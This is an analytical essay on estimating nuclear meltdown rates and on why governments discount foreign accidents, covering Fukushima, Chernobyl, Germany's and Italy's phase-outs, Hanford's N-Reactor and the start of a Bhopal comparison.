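If meltdowns happen at random, independently of one another and at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), the obvious estimate of that rate is the number of meltdowns divided by the number of reactor-years.

Two refinements make the estimate more useful. Most people have some opinion about the risk before they look at the record, perhaps from an engineering study. A mathematical form called a Gamma prior lets them express it as an imaginary record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. They can also give foreign experience a relevance weight, *w*. A weight of 1 treats a foreign reactor as equivalent to one at home, and a weight of 0 ignores it. The estimate becomes:

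rate = (*a* + home accidents + *w* × foreign accidents) ÷ (*b* + home reactor-years + *w* × foreign reactor-years)

Medical statisticians use the same method, called a "power prior", to borrow data from old clinical trials that only partly resemble a new one.

An accident rate is the number of accidents divided by the years of reactor operation, and a discount on foreign experience applies to both. Anyone who thinks Soviet or Japanese reactors are weak evidence about American ones therefore has to discount their many years without accidents as heavily as their few accidents.

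An American in the spring of 2011 could count one accident at home, Three Mile Island, and two abroad, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2011) gives 14,353 reactor-years of experience worldwide up to the end of 2010, of which 3,604 were American. The table leaves out the prior, and its last column counts the three reactors that melted down at Fukushima as three accidents instead of one.

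| How the American treats foreign experience | Reactor-years per accident (Fukushima as one) | Reactor-years per accident (Fukushima as three) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it fully (*w* = 1) | 4,800 | 2,900 |
| Counts it half (*w* = 0.5) | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Ignores it (*w* = 0) | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Drops the foreign accidents but keeps the foreign reactor-years | 14,400 | 14,400 |

The first three rows are all defensible and surprisingly close together. If Fukushima counts once, an American who ignores the rest of the world gets a slightly higher estimate of the risk at home than one who includes it, because the foreign record was a little better than the American one. Counting Fukushima three times reverses the order.

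The last row is mistaken because it counts foreign reactors' years of operation but not their meltdowns. It therefore predicts one meltdown every 138 years for the 104 reactors then operating in the United States, compared with one every 46 years from the pooled record and one every 35 from the American record alone.

Foreign experience mostly adds precision. At the 95 percent confidence level, one accident in 3,604 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate from one in 650 to one in 142,000. With foreign experience included, three accidents in 14,353 reactor-years narrow the range to between one in 1,600 and one in 23,000. So an official who ignores foreign accidents, even one who consistently leaves out foreign reactor-years too, discards most of the evidence against the figure of one per 100,000 reactor-years that was common before Fukushima.

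The choice of record also matters more for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. The American record has none, because the containment at Three Mile Island held, so without a prior the home-only estimate is zero, which is not credible. With a standard default prior (*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0), the estimate is one large release per 7,200 reactor-years from the American record and one per 5,700 from the pooled record. Even with no large releases, the American record is too short to support a much more reassuring figure on its own.

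Countries with fewer reactors have even less operating experience to judge from. In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's plants over 335 reactor-years "impeccable", and a former head of its atomic energy commission put the chance of an accident at "1-in-infinity". Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, calculated how little such a record proves. India had by then reached 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Even if Indian reactors melted down once per 1,000 reactor-years, about twice the world rate by his count, the chance of such a record would be two in three. He found the same error in WASH-1400, the American study of 1975, which called some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown "significant" although its own estimate was one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years.

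### Choosing the weight

Downer writes that Western experts routinely left Chernobyl out of their calculations, but he doesn't say whether they also left out the years that other RBMKs, the same type of reactor, ran without such an accident. Excluding those years would barely change the accident rate. At the end of 2010, only 15 of the world's 441 reactors combined graphite with water cooling, as RBMKs do. Dropping Chernobyl alone leaves two accidents, or one per 7,200 reactor-years. If reactors of this kind had contributed, say, 500 reactor-years, removing those as well would give one per 6,900.

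A worse problem arises when experts decide what to exclude after seeing where the accidents happened. Suppose they exclude every country that has had a meltdown, along with all its reactor-years. Removing the United States, Ukraine and Japan leaves nearly 8,900 reactor-years and no accidents. Each exclusion follows the formula, but this method would leave an accident-free record however dangerous reactors were. Downer objects more generally to treating systems that fail as exceptional and those that don't as normal.

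A reason for discounting a foreign accident is more convincing if it would have led people to exclude that country's record a year earlier. Before March 2011, Japan's 1,495 reactor-years made up a tenth of the world's experience, and people who cited that experience as reassurance do not seem to have objected to including Japan. An accident can reveal real differences that outsiders had not known about, such as TEPCO's poor tsunami calculations. But other countries then need to look for the same weakness at home before giving the accident less weight, since it could have gone unnoticed there as it did in Japan.

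A single weight is also crude. Chernobyl's runaway power surge should get a weight near zero for a light-water reactor, while its operators' ignorance of an earlier near miss should get one much nearer to 1. In principle an analyst could weight each cause separately and add up the rates, but with only three accidents to divide among the causes, the result would mostly reflect the analyst's opinions.

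Raju instead counts every foreign accident in full but lets a country assume its own reactors are safer by some factor, which he suggests estimating from the record of minor incidents. If American reactors are twice as safe as the rest, each foreign reactor-year carried twice the risk and counts as two American ones. The American estimate for 2011 is then three accidents in about 25,100 reactor-years, or one per 8,400.

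This is probably the better way to state what most officials mean. A low *w* expresses doubt about whether foreign reactors are comparable. "Ours are safer" is a stronger claim, and under Raju's rule anyone who makes it must put a number on it. American reactors would have to be about 28 times as safe as foreign ones to get from the world's record to one accident per 100,000 reactor-years. The American record of one meltdown in 3,604 reactor-years does not support that figure.

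Some remarks that sound like disowning a foreign accident don't depend on discounting it. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council and a critic of the industry, told the New York Times in April 2011 that the next nuclear disaster was "more likely to occur abroad than in the U.S." He was giving American operators some credit, but 76 percent of the world's reactors were abroad, so he would have been right even if every reactor were equally dangerous.

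### Published estimates

Estimates of the accident rate differ mainly because people count different things. Raju counted eight damaged cores at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident makes it one per 2,500. Besides Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, his list has a partial meltdown at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989 and two at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980.

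The French cases show how awkward it can be to exclude foreign accidents entirely. France had 1,758 reactor-years of experience by the end of 2010. A French official who counted only that experience and both Saint-Laurent accidents would get a rate of one accident per 880 reactor-years, several times worse than the pooled figure. The official would probably reply, correctly, that both accidents happened in an old gas-cooled reactor type that France no longer ran, but that reply applies the relevance defense to France's own accidents.

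Cochran's figure was one core-damage accident per 1,309 reactor-years. *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*, a newspaper report reposted by the investment service Fuller Treacy Money, notes that some of the accidents he counted were at reactor types no longer in commercial use. It contrasts his rate with the NRC's goal of no more than one accident per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC said every American reactor met the goal, but it based this on calculated probabilities of failures, not on experience.

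Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and warned that more than one could occur somewhere in the world within a decade. Nobody has reported a core melt at a power reactor since. This is only weak evidence against their estimate, because at that rate the world's roughly 440 running reactors would still have a 30 percent chance of going a decade without one.

Other studies counted accidents by severity. Ha-Duong and Journé (2014), in *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, put the historical chance of an accident rated level 7, the top of the international scale, at 14 percent in any five years. Only Chernobyl and Fukushima have received that rating. They caution that the definition of a nuclear accident is fuzzy. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) defines accidents by cost and is much more optimistic about frequency,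 giving a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. With the 388 reactors it assumes, that is an average of one per 34,000 to 84,000 reactor-years. It still describes the outlook as dire, because it puts the average yearly cost of accidents at about the cost of building a new plant. It also finds that accidents were becoming rarer but more severe.

#### Have reactors improved too much for the old record to count?

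The most serious objection to such counts is that they average across sixty years of engineering. Most of the reactors that melted down were old designs, and nobody is proposing to build another RBMK or Fukushima Daiichi. If reactors have become much safer, old accidents deserve a low weight for the same reason that foreign ones might.

The evidence on this is mixed. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* found that accidents had become less frequent, as the objection predicts. Rose and Sweeting looked for signs that operators had learned from experience and found little or no effect, depending on which list of accidents they used. The IAEA publishes no complete list, so they relied on lists compiled by the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. If those lists missed more early accidents than later ones, they would hide some of the improvement. Rose and Sweeting's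 longer paper, *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, examines whether the known accidents are a random sample.

Raju tested the objection. The French company Areva put the core-damage rate of its new reactor, the EPR, at about one per 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju's model allowed for an exponential fall in the accident rate as the industry gained experience, by up to a factor of 50 since the first commercial reactors. Even with Fukushima counted as a single accident, the probability that the true rate was as low as Areva's figure was still about one in 100 billion.

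This result is less damaging than it looks because it depends heavily on the ceiling of 50. Areva's rate requires a more than 500-fold improvement on the historical rate, which Raju had nearly ruled out before he began. He presents the ceiling as a prior assumption and acknowledges that it changes the numbers. Someone who thinks the EPR is fundamentally different from earlier reactors can reject the calculation, but then has no operating record to cite, only the kind of analysis that gave one per 100,000 for the older plants.

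The objection was weaker still for the old reactors that were already running in 2011.

### A fire in a clean room

By this arithmetic, foreign accidents deserve some discount, perhaps a large one if the design was unusual. Officials in 1986 and 2011 often discounted them much more than that, and people outside government and the nuclear industry do this too.

*Distancing Through Differencing*, by Cook and Woods, describes a chemical fire at a large plant that made high-technology products. The fire broke out in a clean room during maintenance on a processing machine. Safety systems detected it and automatically put it out by shutting off the chemicals feeding it. The fire was close to an ideal warning because it exposed a hazard and the safety systems worked.

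Other staff who reviewed the fire mostly found reasons why it did not concern them. They concentrated on differences, some real and some imaginary, between its place, people and circumstances and their own. Cook and Woods stress that this happens in generally very good organizations, and they treat it as an obstacle to learning that careful people create for themselves.

This case shows that people can dismiss an accident without a foreign rival to blame or an election to win, though one case cannot show how common the habit is. It also suggests that people do this partly because they know their own workplace in detail and can list dozens of ways it differs from another. They rarely know the other workplace well enough to list as many similarities.

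### Blaming the outsider

Psychologists have studied a less innocent explanation, that people blame outsiders' failures on character and their own group's failures on circumstances. In a 1974 experiment, Donald Taylor and Vaishna Jaggi asked 30 Hindu office clerks in southern India to explain good and bad behavior by imaginary Hindus and Muslims. The clerks tended to attribute a Hindu's good behavior to his character and his bad behavior to his situation, and to do the reverse for Muslims.

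The finding has not held up consistently elsewhere. Miles Hewstone and Colleen Ward repeated the experiment in the 1980s with Malay and Chinese students in Malaysia and Singapore. The Malay students favored their own group, but the Chinese students did not, and those in Malaysia favored the Malays. In 2006 Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of a related idea, that individuals explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character. The average effect was close to zero (between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, depending on the measure), but the predicted difference did appear for negative events, the kind at issue here.

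The experiments make it plausible that an American would see a tired Soviet operator as careless but a tired American operator as overworked. But none of the participants were engineers judging a reactor, so the experiments are poor evidence that group feeling drives what a nuclear regulator writes.

Surveys suggest that the public does not automatically dismiss a foreign accident. Vivianne Visschers and Michael Siegrist questioned the same 790 people in Switzerland five months before Fukushima and again just after it. Acceptance of nuclear power and trust both fell, although the accident was in Japan and Switzerland has no coast. People's earlier trust in the industry and the authorities strongly predicted their trust afterwards. In the United States after Chernobyl, by contrast, confidence in domestic plants rose during an industry campaign about containment, but the two cases differ in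 too many ways to compare directly.

### Who pays if the accident counts

Institutions have reasons that ordinary citizens lack for discounting a foreign accident, and the most obvious is money. India's liability law of 2010 capped compensation for a nuclear accident at about 25 billion rupees (some $420 million) and let the state-owned operator recover part of it from a supplier of substandard equipment. Foreign suppliers were reluctant to accept even this limited liability.

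Raju thinks this reveals what they really believe about the risk. Officials of the Indian operator had estimated the core-damage rate of two Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam at one per ten million reactor-years. If that were right, insuring a reactor for the full capped amount should cost about 2,500 rupees ($40) a year. Raju instead used the historical accident rate and damages of $200 billion, one estimate for Fukushima, and got an insurance cost of 0.56 rupees per kilowatt-hour, roughly a tenth of the price of electricity.

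His second figure is too high because he counts $200 billion for each of the three Fukushima reactors and again for Three Mile Island, which did little damage outside the plant. Counting it once each for Chernobyl and Fukushima gives about 0.22 rupees, still hundreds of thousands of times what the official rate implies under the cap. His inference about what the suppliers believed is shakier. A company could sincerely think an accident almost impossible and still refuse the risk because one would bankrupt it or because it distrusts a foreign court. The incentive to discount foreign accidents exists either way, because any insurer who gave them their full weight would charge more.

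Existing plants create another incentive to discount foreign accidents. Downer points out that making an old reactor much more resistant to earthquakes can take so much work that it might be more practical to demolish and rebuild it. An official who accepts that a foreign accident applies to such a plant may therefore have to accept losing it. Governments with reactors on order have a similar problem, and few of them seem to have changed their plans after Fukushima. By Downer's figures, 547 reactors were proposed, planned or under construction worldwide before the accident and 558 a year after it.

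Regulators have an interest in protecting their authority. The NRC's 2004 guidelines on talking to the public, which Downer quotes, advised staff to avoid phrases such as "I cannot guarantee" because they contribute to public outrage. The guidelines counted it a success when people used the agency's talking points to make decisions. Experts were franker among themselves. A summary of a 2010 meeting between NASA and the NRC emphasized the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful, and cautioned on the same page that overly detailed models "may erode decisionmaker confidence."

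Regulators also have legal reasons to discount a foreign accident further. Once a regulator has formally declared a hazard negligible, it will struggle to justify making companies spend money on it. If it then admits that a foreign meltdown is relevant to the plants it regulates, it invites people to question every license it granted on the old assumption.

### Ambiguity or deceit?

These incentives do not show that officials are lying. Downer considers most nuclear experts sincere and puts more weight on real ambiguity in the evidence.

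Energy researchers sincerely disagree about how much relevance weight to give a foreign accident. No measurement will settle how much of the world's experience to pool or how much to infer from a handful of accidents. Casualty estimates also depend on judgment. Published figures for Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from about 4,000 to 985,000. Researchers have to decide early on how much radioactive material escaped, how low doses affect the body, and whether a shortened life counts as a death, and few readers ever see those choices.

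Downer also argues that doubts tend to get lost as specialists pass their results to one another as bare numbers. The person who announces that a meltdown is a one-in-a-million event may be repeating in good faith a figure that the specialists who calculated it would have hedged. Downer thinks any deception lies in presenting a contestable judgment as a settled fact.

The World Nuclear Association's behavior in 2011 fits this account, though imperfectly. In January it declared that even a severe core melt with a breached containment "could not in fact create a major radiological disaster from any Western reactor design". According to Raju, for a few days after the Fukushima accident began it maintained that the only major release had come from the pools of used fuel, not the reactors. Then it conceded that its statement "did not apply to all" Western designs. At each stage the facts were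 unclear enough that someone could have believed what the association said, but it also conceded as little as possible each time.

Uncertainty alone would not produce that pattern, because some nuclear authorities would then give a foreign accident too much weight and others too little. Anti-nuclear groups do tend to give it too much. Within days of Chernobyl, American groups declared that the same could happen at home. The industry and its regulators have mostly given foreign accidents too little weight. Genuine uncertainty about the right weight let each side choose its own, and each usually chose one that suited its interests.

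## When have governments accepted that a foreign disaster applied to them?

Less than four months after the Fukushima accident, Germany's parliament passed a law to close all 17 of the country's reactors. It replaced a law that Chancellor Angela Merkel had pushed through in the autumn of 2010, which let the reactors run for an average of 12 more years and gave her good reason to dismiss the accident. Italian voters also turned against nuclear power after Chernobyl and again after Fukushima, and the United States shut down the American reactor that most resembled Chernobyl's.

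### Germany

In a television interview two days after the tsunami, Merkel still sounded much like other leaders. She said German plants had kept improving, but that events in Japan were a reason to look at them again, according to the federal government's transcript (Bundesregierung, 2011). The next day she suspended the extension for three months. Operators had to shut down the seven oldest reactors, and an eighth that was already idle, Krümmel, stayed closed.

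Merkel gave her full argument to the Bundestag on 9 June, in the speech *Der Weg zur Energie der Zukunft* (Merkel, 2011). She said she had accepted the "residual risk" of nuclear power, the small chance of disaster that remains after every precaution. She had been convinced that, as far as anyone could judge, such a disaster would not happen in a high-tech country with high safety standards, but now one had. Everyone knew that Germany would not have a tsunami like Japan's, she said, but the issue was whether politicians could rely on experts' risk assumptions and probability analyses.

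Merkel therefore acknowledged the difference that the relevance defense depends on, but said it did not matter. Chernobyl had evidently not shaken her confidence in the same way, presumably because she did not think the Soviet Union had high safety standards.

Her argument was about how well anyone knew the risk, so good news about German plants did not necessarily undermine it. In May the government's Reactor Safety Commission had reported that they appeared better prepared than Fukushima for flooding and loss of power. A second panel, the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, included a cardinal and the sociologist Ulrich Beck. It concluded that the accident might not have changed the risks but had changed how people saw them, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Developments in Germany following the nuclear disaster in Japan*. The Ethics Commission's *Germany's energy transition*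 (2011) says that even citizens outside the anti-nuclear movement no longer wanted to leave the possibility of an uncontrollable catastrophe to expert committees. The commission recommended closing the reactors within a decade, which it thought possible because Germany had less risky ways to make electricity.

Merkel's inference was reasonable but not conclusive. German engineers had not necessarily made mistakes like TEPCO's, but anyone who had trusted Japanese regulation had reason to wonder what else they had misjudged.

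The Bundestag passed the new law on 30 June by a large majority. The eight closed reactors lost their operating licenses in August, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and none of the 17 reactors has reopened.

#### The election in Baden-Württemberg

Many Germans suspected that Merkel had announced the suspension for electoral reasons. Baden-Württemberg, a state with four working reactors, was due to vote 13 days later, on 27 March. Her party, the CDU, had led the state since 1953. DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011) describes leaked minutes of a meeting between the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, and business leaders on the day of the announcement. According to the minutes, Brüderle said that politicians were under pressure from the coming state elections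 and that their decisions were not always very rational. He said the report was wrong, and the head of the business federation said the minutes had misstated the minister's words.

The CDU lost power anyway. World Nuclear News reported in *Greens take reins in German state* that the Greens had doubled their share of the vote. They went on to lead the new government.

The election helps explain why Merkel acted within three days, but less well why she made the closures permanent after losing it. Still, nuclear power was the Greens' signature issue, and she could expect to face it in every later election. In *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games*, Schneider (2025) reviews the competing explanations and finds electoral motives more plausible than a real change of belief. Part of the evidence is that Markus Söder, a Bavarian minister who was among the first to call for the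 suspension, later changed his mind on several other issues before elections, in line with the polls. Merkel's own memoir mentions the state elections and a 45-kilometer human chain of protesters that ended at one of the state's nuclear plants. Other researchers whom Schneider cites credit changed beliefs, and one team dismissed the state election as too minor to drive federal policy. Either motive could have led Merkel to close the plants in the spring of 2011, so her behavior cannot show which mattered more.

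The choice of reactors suggests some haste. The government closed the oldest ones before anyone had reviewed them, and the Reactor Safety Commission then found no consistent link between a plant's age or design and how well it would withstand a disaster.

Germany had also been preparing to leave nuclear power for a long time. In 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, the conservative premier of Lower Saxony gave up a planned fuel-reprocessing plant at Gorleben in the face of mass protests. Inside Story calls this the anti-nuclear movement's second big victory, after it stopped a reactor at Wyhl. In 2002, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a phase-out law that would probably have closed the last reactor in the early 2020s. Merkel's law closed eight reactors sooner and set firm dates, but it ended nuclear power at about the same time. The German industry's main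 loss after Fukushima was an extension granted less than a year earlier.

### Italy

Italy had three working power reactors when Chernobyl exploded, and none was much like the Soviet reactor. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, Caorso and Trino were light-water plants. Latina, the smallest, used graphite, as Chernobyl's did, but was cooled by gas like British reactors.

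In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power: the government's power to impose a site on local authorities, payments to towns that accepted a plant, and the state utility's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None was about closing the plants, but more than 70 percent voted against the industry on each, and the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power in general. The Latina plant closed that December and the other two closed in 1990.

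By 2009 Silvio Berlusconi's government was trying to bring nuclear power back to Italy. Parliament passed a law to allow it, and the Italian utility Enel had agreed with France's EDF to build four large light-water reactors, according to Electricity Forum's *Italian senate approves return of nuclear power*. After Fukushima the government paused the plan for at least a year, then tried to repeal part of its own law, which might have made an upcoming referendum unnecessary. Berlusconi said he wanted to give public opinion time to calm down. The courts let the referendum go ahead in June 2011, and about 94 percent of those who voted rejected the plan.

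In 2011, the Italian government had not accepted that Fukushima applied to Italy. It expected voters to think it did, and tried to delay the decision until their concern faded. Even the 94 percent vote against nuclear power is hard to interpret. An Italian referendum of this kind counts only if more than half of the electorate votes, so many supporters of nuclear power had a reason to stay at home. Turnout was about 55 percent, and the ballot also covered unpopular laws on water privatization and on Berlusconi's protection from prosecution, which probably brought out some of his opponents.

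In June 2026 Italy's lower house passed a bill to allow nuclear power again, by 155 votes to 86, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*. The government expected the Senate to approve it by the end of July and would then have a year to write the detailed rules. Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni had promised the law "by the summer", Brussels Signal's *Italy prepares for a nuclear return* (2026) reported. Her energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, argues that "latest generation" reactors would cut carbon emissions and secure the country's energy supply. By calling them "latest generation", he distinguishes the new plants from the ones Italians voted against. This is a version of the argument that a foreign disaster isn't relevant at home, but it relies on the reactors' age instead of their nationality.

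No one will be able to build a reactor under the law for years. Most of the opposition voted against it, and La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *A 40 anni da Chernobyl il nuovo sì al nucleare italiano* points out that they could call a third referendum, or stop the program if they won an election.

### The American reactor most like Chernobyl's

The N-Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, made about a fifth of the plutonium for American nuclear weapons and sold its steam to a power station next door. It belonged to the Department of Energy, so the NRC did not regulate it. It was the only American reactor that combined graphite with water cooling, and it had no containment building.

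The people who ran the N-Reactor at first denied that the Chernobyl disaster applied to it. One official called the reactor "meltdown proof", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubles Plague U.S. Nuclear Plant Akin to Chernobyl*. The two designs did differ in ways besides the N-Reactor's safer response to losing water. U.S. News & World Report explained that the N-Reactor's building had filters to trap radioactive particles, its metal fuel carried heat away better than Chernobyl's, and operators could stop the chain reaction by dropping in balls containing boron.

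But the more people believed the commercial industry's advertisements about containment, the worse the N-Reactor looked.

Three internal audits found nothing drastically wrong. The department also hired six outside experts, who reported that December. Physics Today's *DOE shuts N-Reactor for safety repairs but fears persist* says all six considered an accident like Chernobyl's either "impossible" or "not plausible". They still found serious faults, most of which had little to do with how the Soviet accident began. An accident could produce about 16 times as much explosive hydrogen as in a typical commercial pressurized-water reactor, and the N-Reactor had no system to detect or control it. Engineers had designed the building to withstand only 5 pounds per square inch of pressure, compared with about 50 at a modern American plant and 26 at Chernobyl.

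One of the six was Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the review of WASH-1400. The reactor's defenders often cited its 23 years without a serious accident. Lewis replied that the record was too short to show how likely such an accident was.

Lewis and the panel's chairman, Louis Roddis, wanted the reactor closed for good. The department agreed only to a six-month shutdown for repairs. "National security reasons do not allow the permanent shutdown of the N-reactor", Under Secretary Joseph Salgado said in the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. He also rejected a containment dome, because the reactor was too near the end of its life for a dome to be worth the money.

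The N-Reactor shut down that winter and never ran again. By February 1988 the repairs were nearly finished, at a cost of $70 million, but the department now preferred to mothball it. The Los Angeles Times' *$70-Million Overhaul of Nuclear Reactor Nearly Done* attributes this to the budget and a comfortable stock of plutonium, which a new arms treaty with the Soviet Union might increase further. IEER's *To Reprocess or Not to Reprocess*, from a research group critical of the weapons program, attributes the permanent closure to safety problems raised after Chernobyl. Both explanations are probably partly right. Chernobyl led to the shutdown, and by the time the reactor was ready to restart, the government had little need for it. Its graphite was also swelling, which would have forced it to close by the mid-1990s. In 2012, workers finished sealing it for long-term storage.

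Chernobyl also led the department to review weapons reactors with designs very different from the RBMK's. At Savannah River in South Carolina, where the reactors used heavy water instead of graphite, the department cut maximum power to 45 percent. In August 1988 operators there tried to restart a reactor in which helium-3 had built up and was absorbing neutrons. They did not understand why the chain reaction kept dying out and pulled out more control rods, much as Chernobyl's operators had done when xenon built up. Physics Today's *DOE Wants New Weapons Reactors to Replace Aging, Troubled Ones* reports that the resulting surges were tiny and that the department found no loss of control. Still, the incident shows that a review limited to graphite reactors would have been too narrow.

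### Did Chernobyl stop countries from building reactors?

A country can also quietly accept that a foreign accident applies to it, by not building its next reactor. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, looked for this in IAEA data on the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant. They counted the reactors running in each country each year and compared the average yearly change before and after Chernobyl. They repeated the comparison separately for the 15 countries that were solidly democratic in 1985 and for the other 19.

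| | Change in yearly growth after Chernobyl (reactors per country) | With control for income per person | With control for each country's long-run trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| Democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| Other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The effect in democracies is large, since the average democracy had been adding about one reactor a year. In the other countries, the simple comparison shows no change, and the two comparisons with controls show a much smaller effect than in democracies.

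But democracies also started with far more reactors, 294 of the world's 363 in 1985. Relative to the size of the 1985 fleets, the declines in the two columns with controls are about 5 to 6 percent a year in democracies and 8 percent elsewhere. By that measure, democracies reacted more strongly only when the controls are left out. The comparison is also awkward because the "other" group includes Russia and Ukraine, which went through the accident and then the collapse of the Soviet Union.

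It is also unclear how much of the decline Chernobyl caused. The study counts reactors in operation, not decisions to build them, and a reactor takes many years to build. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors years before Chernobyl, so the supply of newly finished American reactors would have run out around 1990 even without the accident. Oil prices had also collapsed in early 1986, which made alternatives to nuclear power more attractive. A simple before-and-after comparison counts all of this as an effect of Chernobyl. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown in democracies came from longer construction delays. That makes an immediate effect more believable, since regulators and protesters could delay a plant that was nearly finished. But *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*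 (2020) finds that decentralized government, especially in very democratic countries, also makes coal and hydroelectric plants slower and more expensive to build, so nuclear accidents are not the only cause of such delays.

The study has stronger evidence about who used the accident. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues matched donations from fossil fuel companies with about 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. After Chernobyl, but not before, members voted for nuclear power less often when they received more of this money, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after the accident, but they did not speak more than others about other questions of public safety. Donors may have picked politicians who were already changing their minds,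 so the American result does not prove that money changed votes, but it is consistent with the British one. Coal and oil interests had as much to gain from emphasizing Chernobyl as the nuclear industry had from playing it down.

Treating a foreign accident as a warning can also do harm. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the world lost 318 million years of life to air pollution because it built fewer reactors after Chernobyl, though they warn against taking the number literally and could not put a value on the accidents avoided. They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and that such plants had more incidents. They cite an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that Germany's reactor closures after 2011 cost society three to eight billion euros a year, largely because fossil fuel plants polluted more. Merkel had told the Bundestag that the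 consequences of a nuclear disaster would far exceed the risks of any other energy source. That may be true of the worst case, but pollution from coal plants kills people even when the plants are running normally.

### Why these countries and not others?

Four conditions might make a foreign accident hard to dismiss: similar technology, respect for the country that had it, organized opposition at home, and the ability to do without nuclear plants. Sweden and the United States are useful comparisons because both kept reactors running. Sweden held a referendum in 1980, a year after Three Mile Island, and its parliament then decided to close all the country's reactors by 2010. In 2011, the United States had many reactors with the same type of containment as Fukushima's.

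| Case | Similar technology? | Respected country? | Organized opposition? | Able to manage without? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 1987 | Barely | No | Strong | Yes, only three plants | Closed all by 1990 |
| Italy, 2011 | Partly | Yes | Strong | Yes, nothing built yet | Dropped its plans |
| Germany, 2011 | Partly | Yes | Strong | Yes, given a decade | Closed all by 2023 |
| N-Reactor | Closest in the country | No | Some | Not in 1986, but yes by 1988 | Closed |
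| Sweden, 1980 | Partly | Yes | Strong | No | Still runs six reactors |
| US, 2011 | Yes, same containment | Yes | Some | Not easily | Kept them, with added equipment |

Some governments accepted that a foreign disaster applied to them even though their technology was different, and others with similar technology did not. Italy closed light-water plants because of Chernobyl, which had a different type of reactor, while the United States kept reactors much like Fukushima's. Respect for Japan was central to Merkel's argument, but Italians did not need to admire the Soviet Union to vote as they did. In Sweden, opposition to nuclear power was strong and the accident at Three Mile Island had happened in a country Swedes respected. But Sweden completed six more reactors after its referendum, came to depend on its reactors for about half of its electricity, and dropped the phase-out in 2010.

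The condition that best fits the outcomes is whether a country could manage without the plants. The N-Reactor is the clearest example. In December 1986 the US government refused to close it permanently because it needed the plutonium. Fourteen months later the government was ready to give the reactor up, even though $70 million of work had made it safer. In Germany, the Ethics Commission justified closing eight reactors at once partly on the grounds that they were surplus capacity. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, and it is easier to judge afterwards whether a country could manage without its plants.

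The last German closures fit this pattern less well. By 2022 Russia had cut off most of its gas, and Germany was burning more coal, yet the government gave its last three reactors only a few extra months. Schneider attributes this mainly to the Greens, who were back in government and saw opposition to nuclear power as part of their identity. The operators had also spent a decade preparing to close the reactors. A country that has accepted that a foreign disaster applies to it can build its laws, companies and parties around that decision, and these can outlast the conditions that made the decision easy.

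## Does the same happen outside nuclear power?

Claims that foreign reactors differ from those at home can go untested for decades, because serious nuclear accidents are rare. In other industries, similar claims have sometimes been tested within months. After the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, during Europe's mad cow crisis, and after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, people argued that the problem was foreign. These three cases were chosen because later events tested that argument, so they show how such arguments fail but can't be used to estimate how often. The Soviet and Japanese cases have the same selection problem. A fourth claim, about cattle in Australia and New Zealand, has held up.

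### Bhopal and its sister plant

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The water reacted with the chemical, and the heat drove more than 40 tons of gas over the poor neighborhoods nearby. According to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012), about 3,800 people died immediately.

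Union Carbide also made MIC at a plant of similar design in Institute, West Virginia. At first the company stressed how alike the two plants were, and a spokesman said that safety standards at Bhopal were no different from those at its American plants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *India-type leak less likely here*. This answered the charge that the company ran a more dangerous plant in a poorer country, but it also implied that the same accident could happen in West Virginia. Jones (2016), in *Corporate Killing*, a book hostile to the company, argues that this is why Carbide had to stop making MIC at Institute until it knew what had gone wrong at Bhopal.

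Other Americans were already pointing to differences. Jeff Leonard of the Conservation Foundation, an environmental group, told the Monitor that such errors were much less likely in the United States because Americans were more aware of chemical dangers. Jack McGraw, who led a task force on Bhopal at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said in EPA Journal's *The Aftermath of Bhopal* (1985) that "it could happen here, but the probability is low".

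On 20 March 1985 Carbide presented the results of its own investigation and changed its position. The chairman, Warren Anderson, used the compliance defense. He blamed gross violations of safety procedures and said that the Bhopal plant "should not have been operating", Time reported. Jackson Browning, the vice president for safety, added the relevance defense, saying of Institute, "We can confidently say: it can't happen here".

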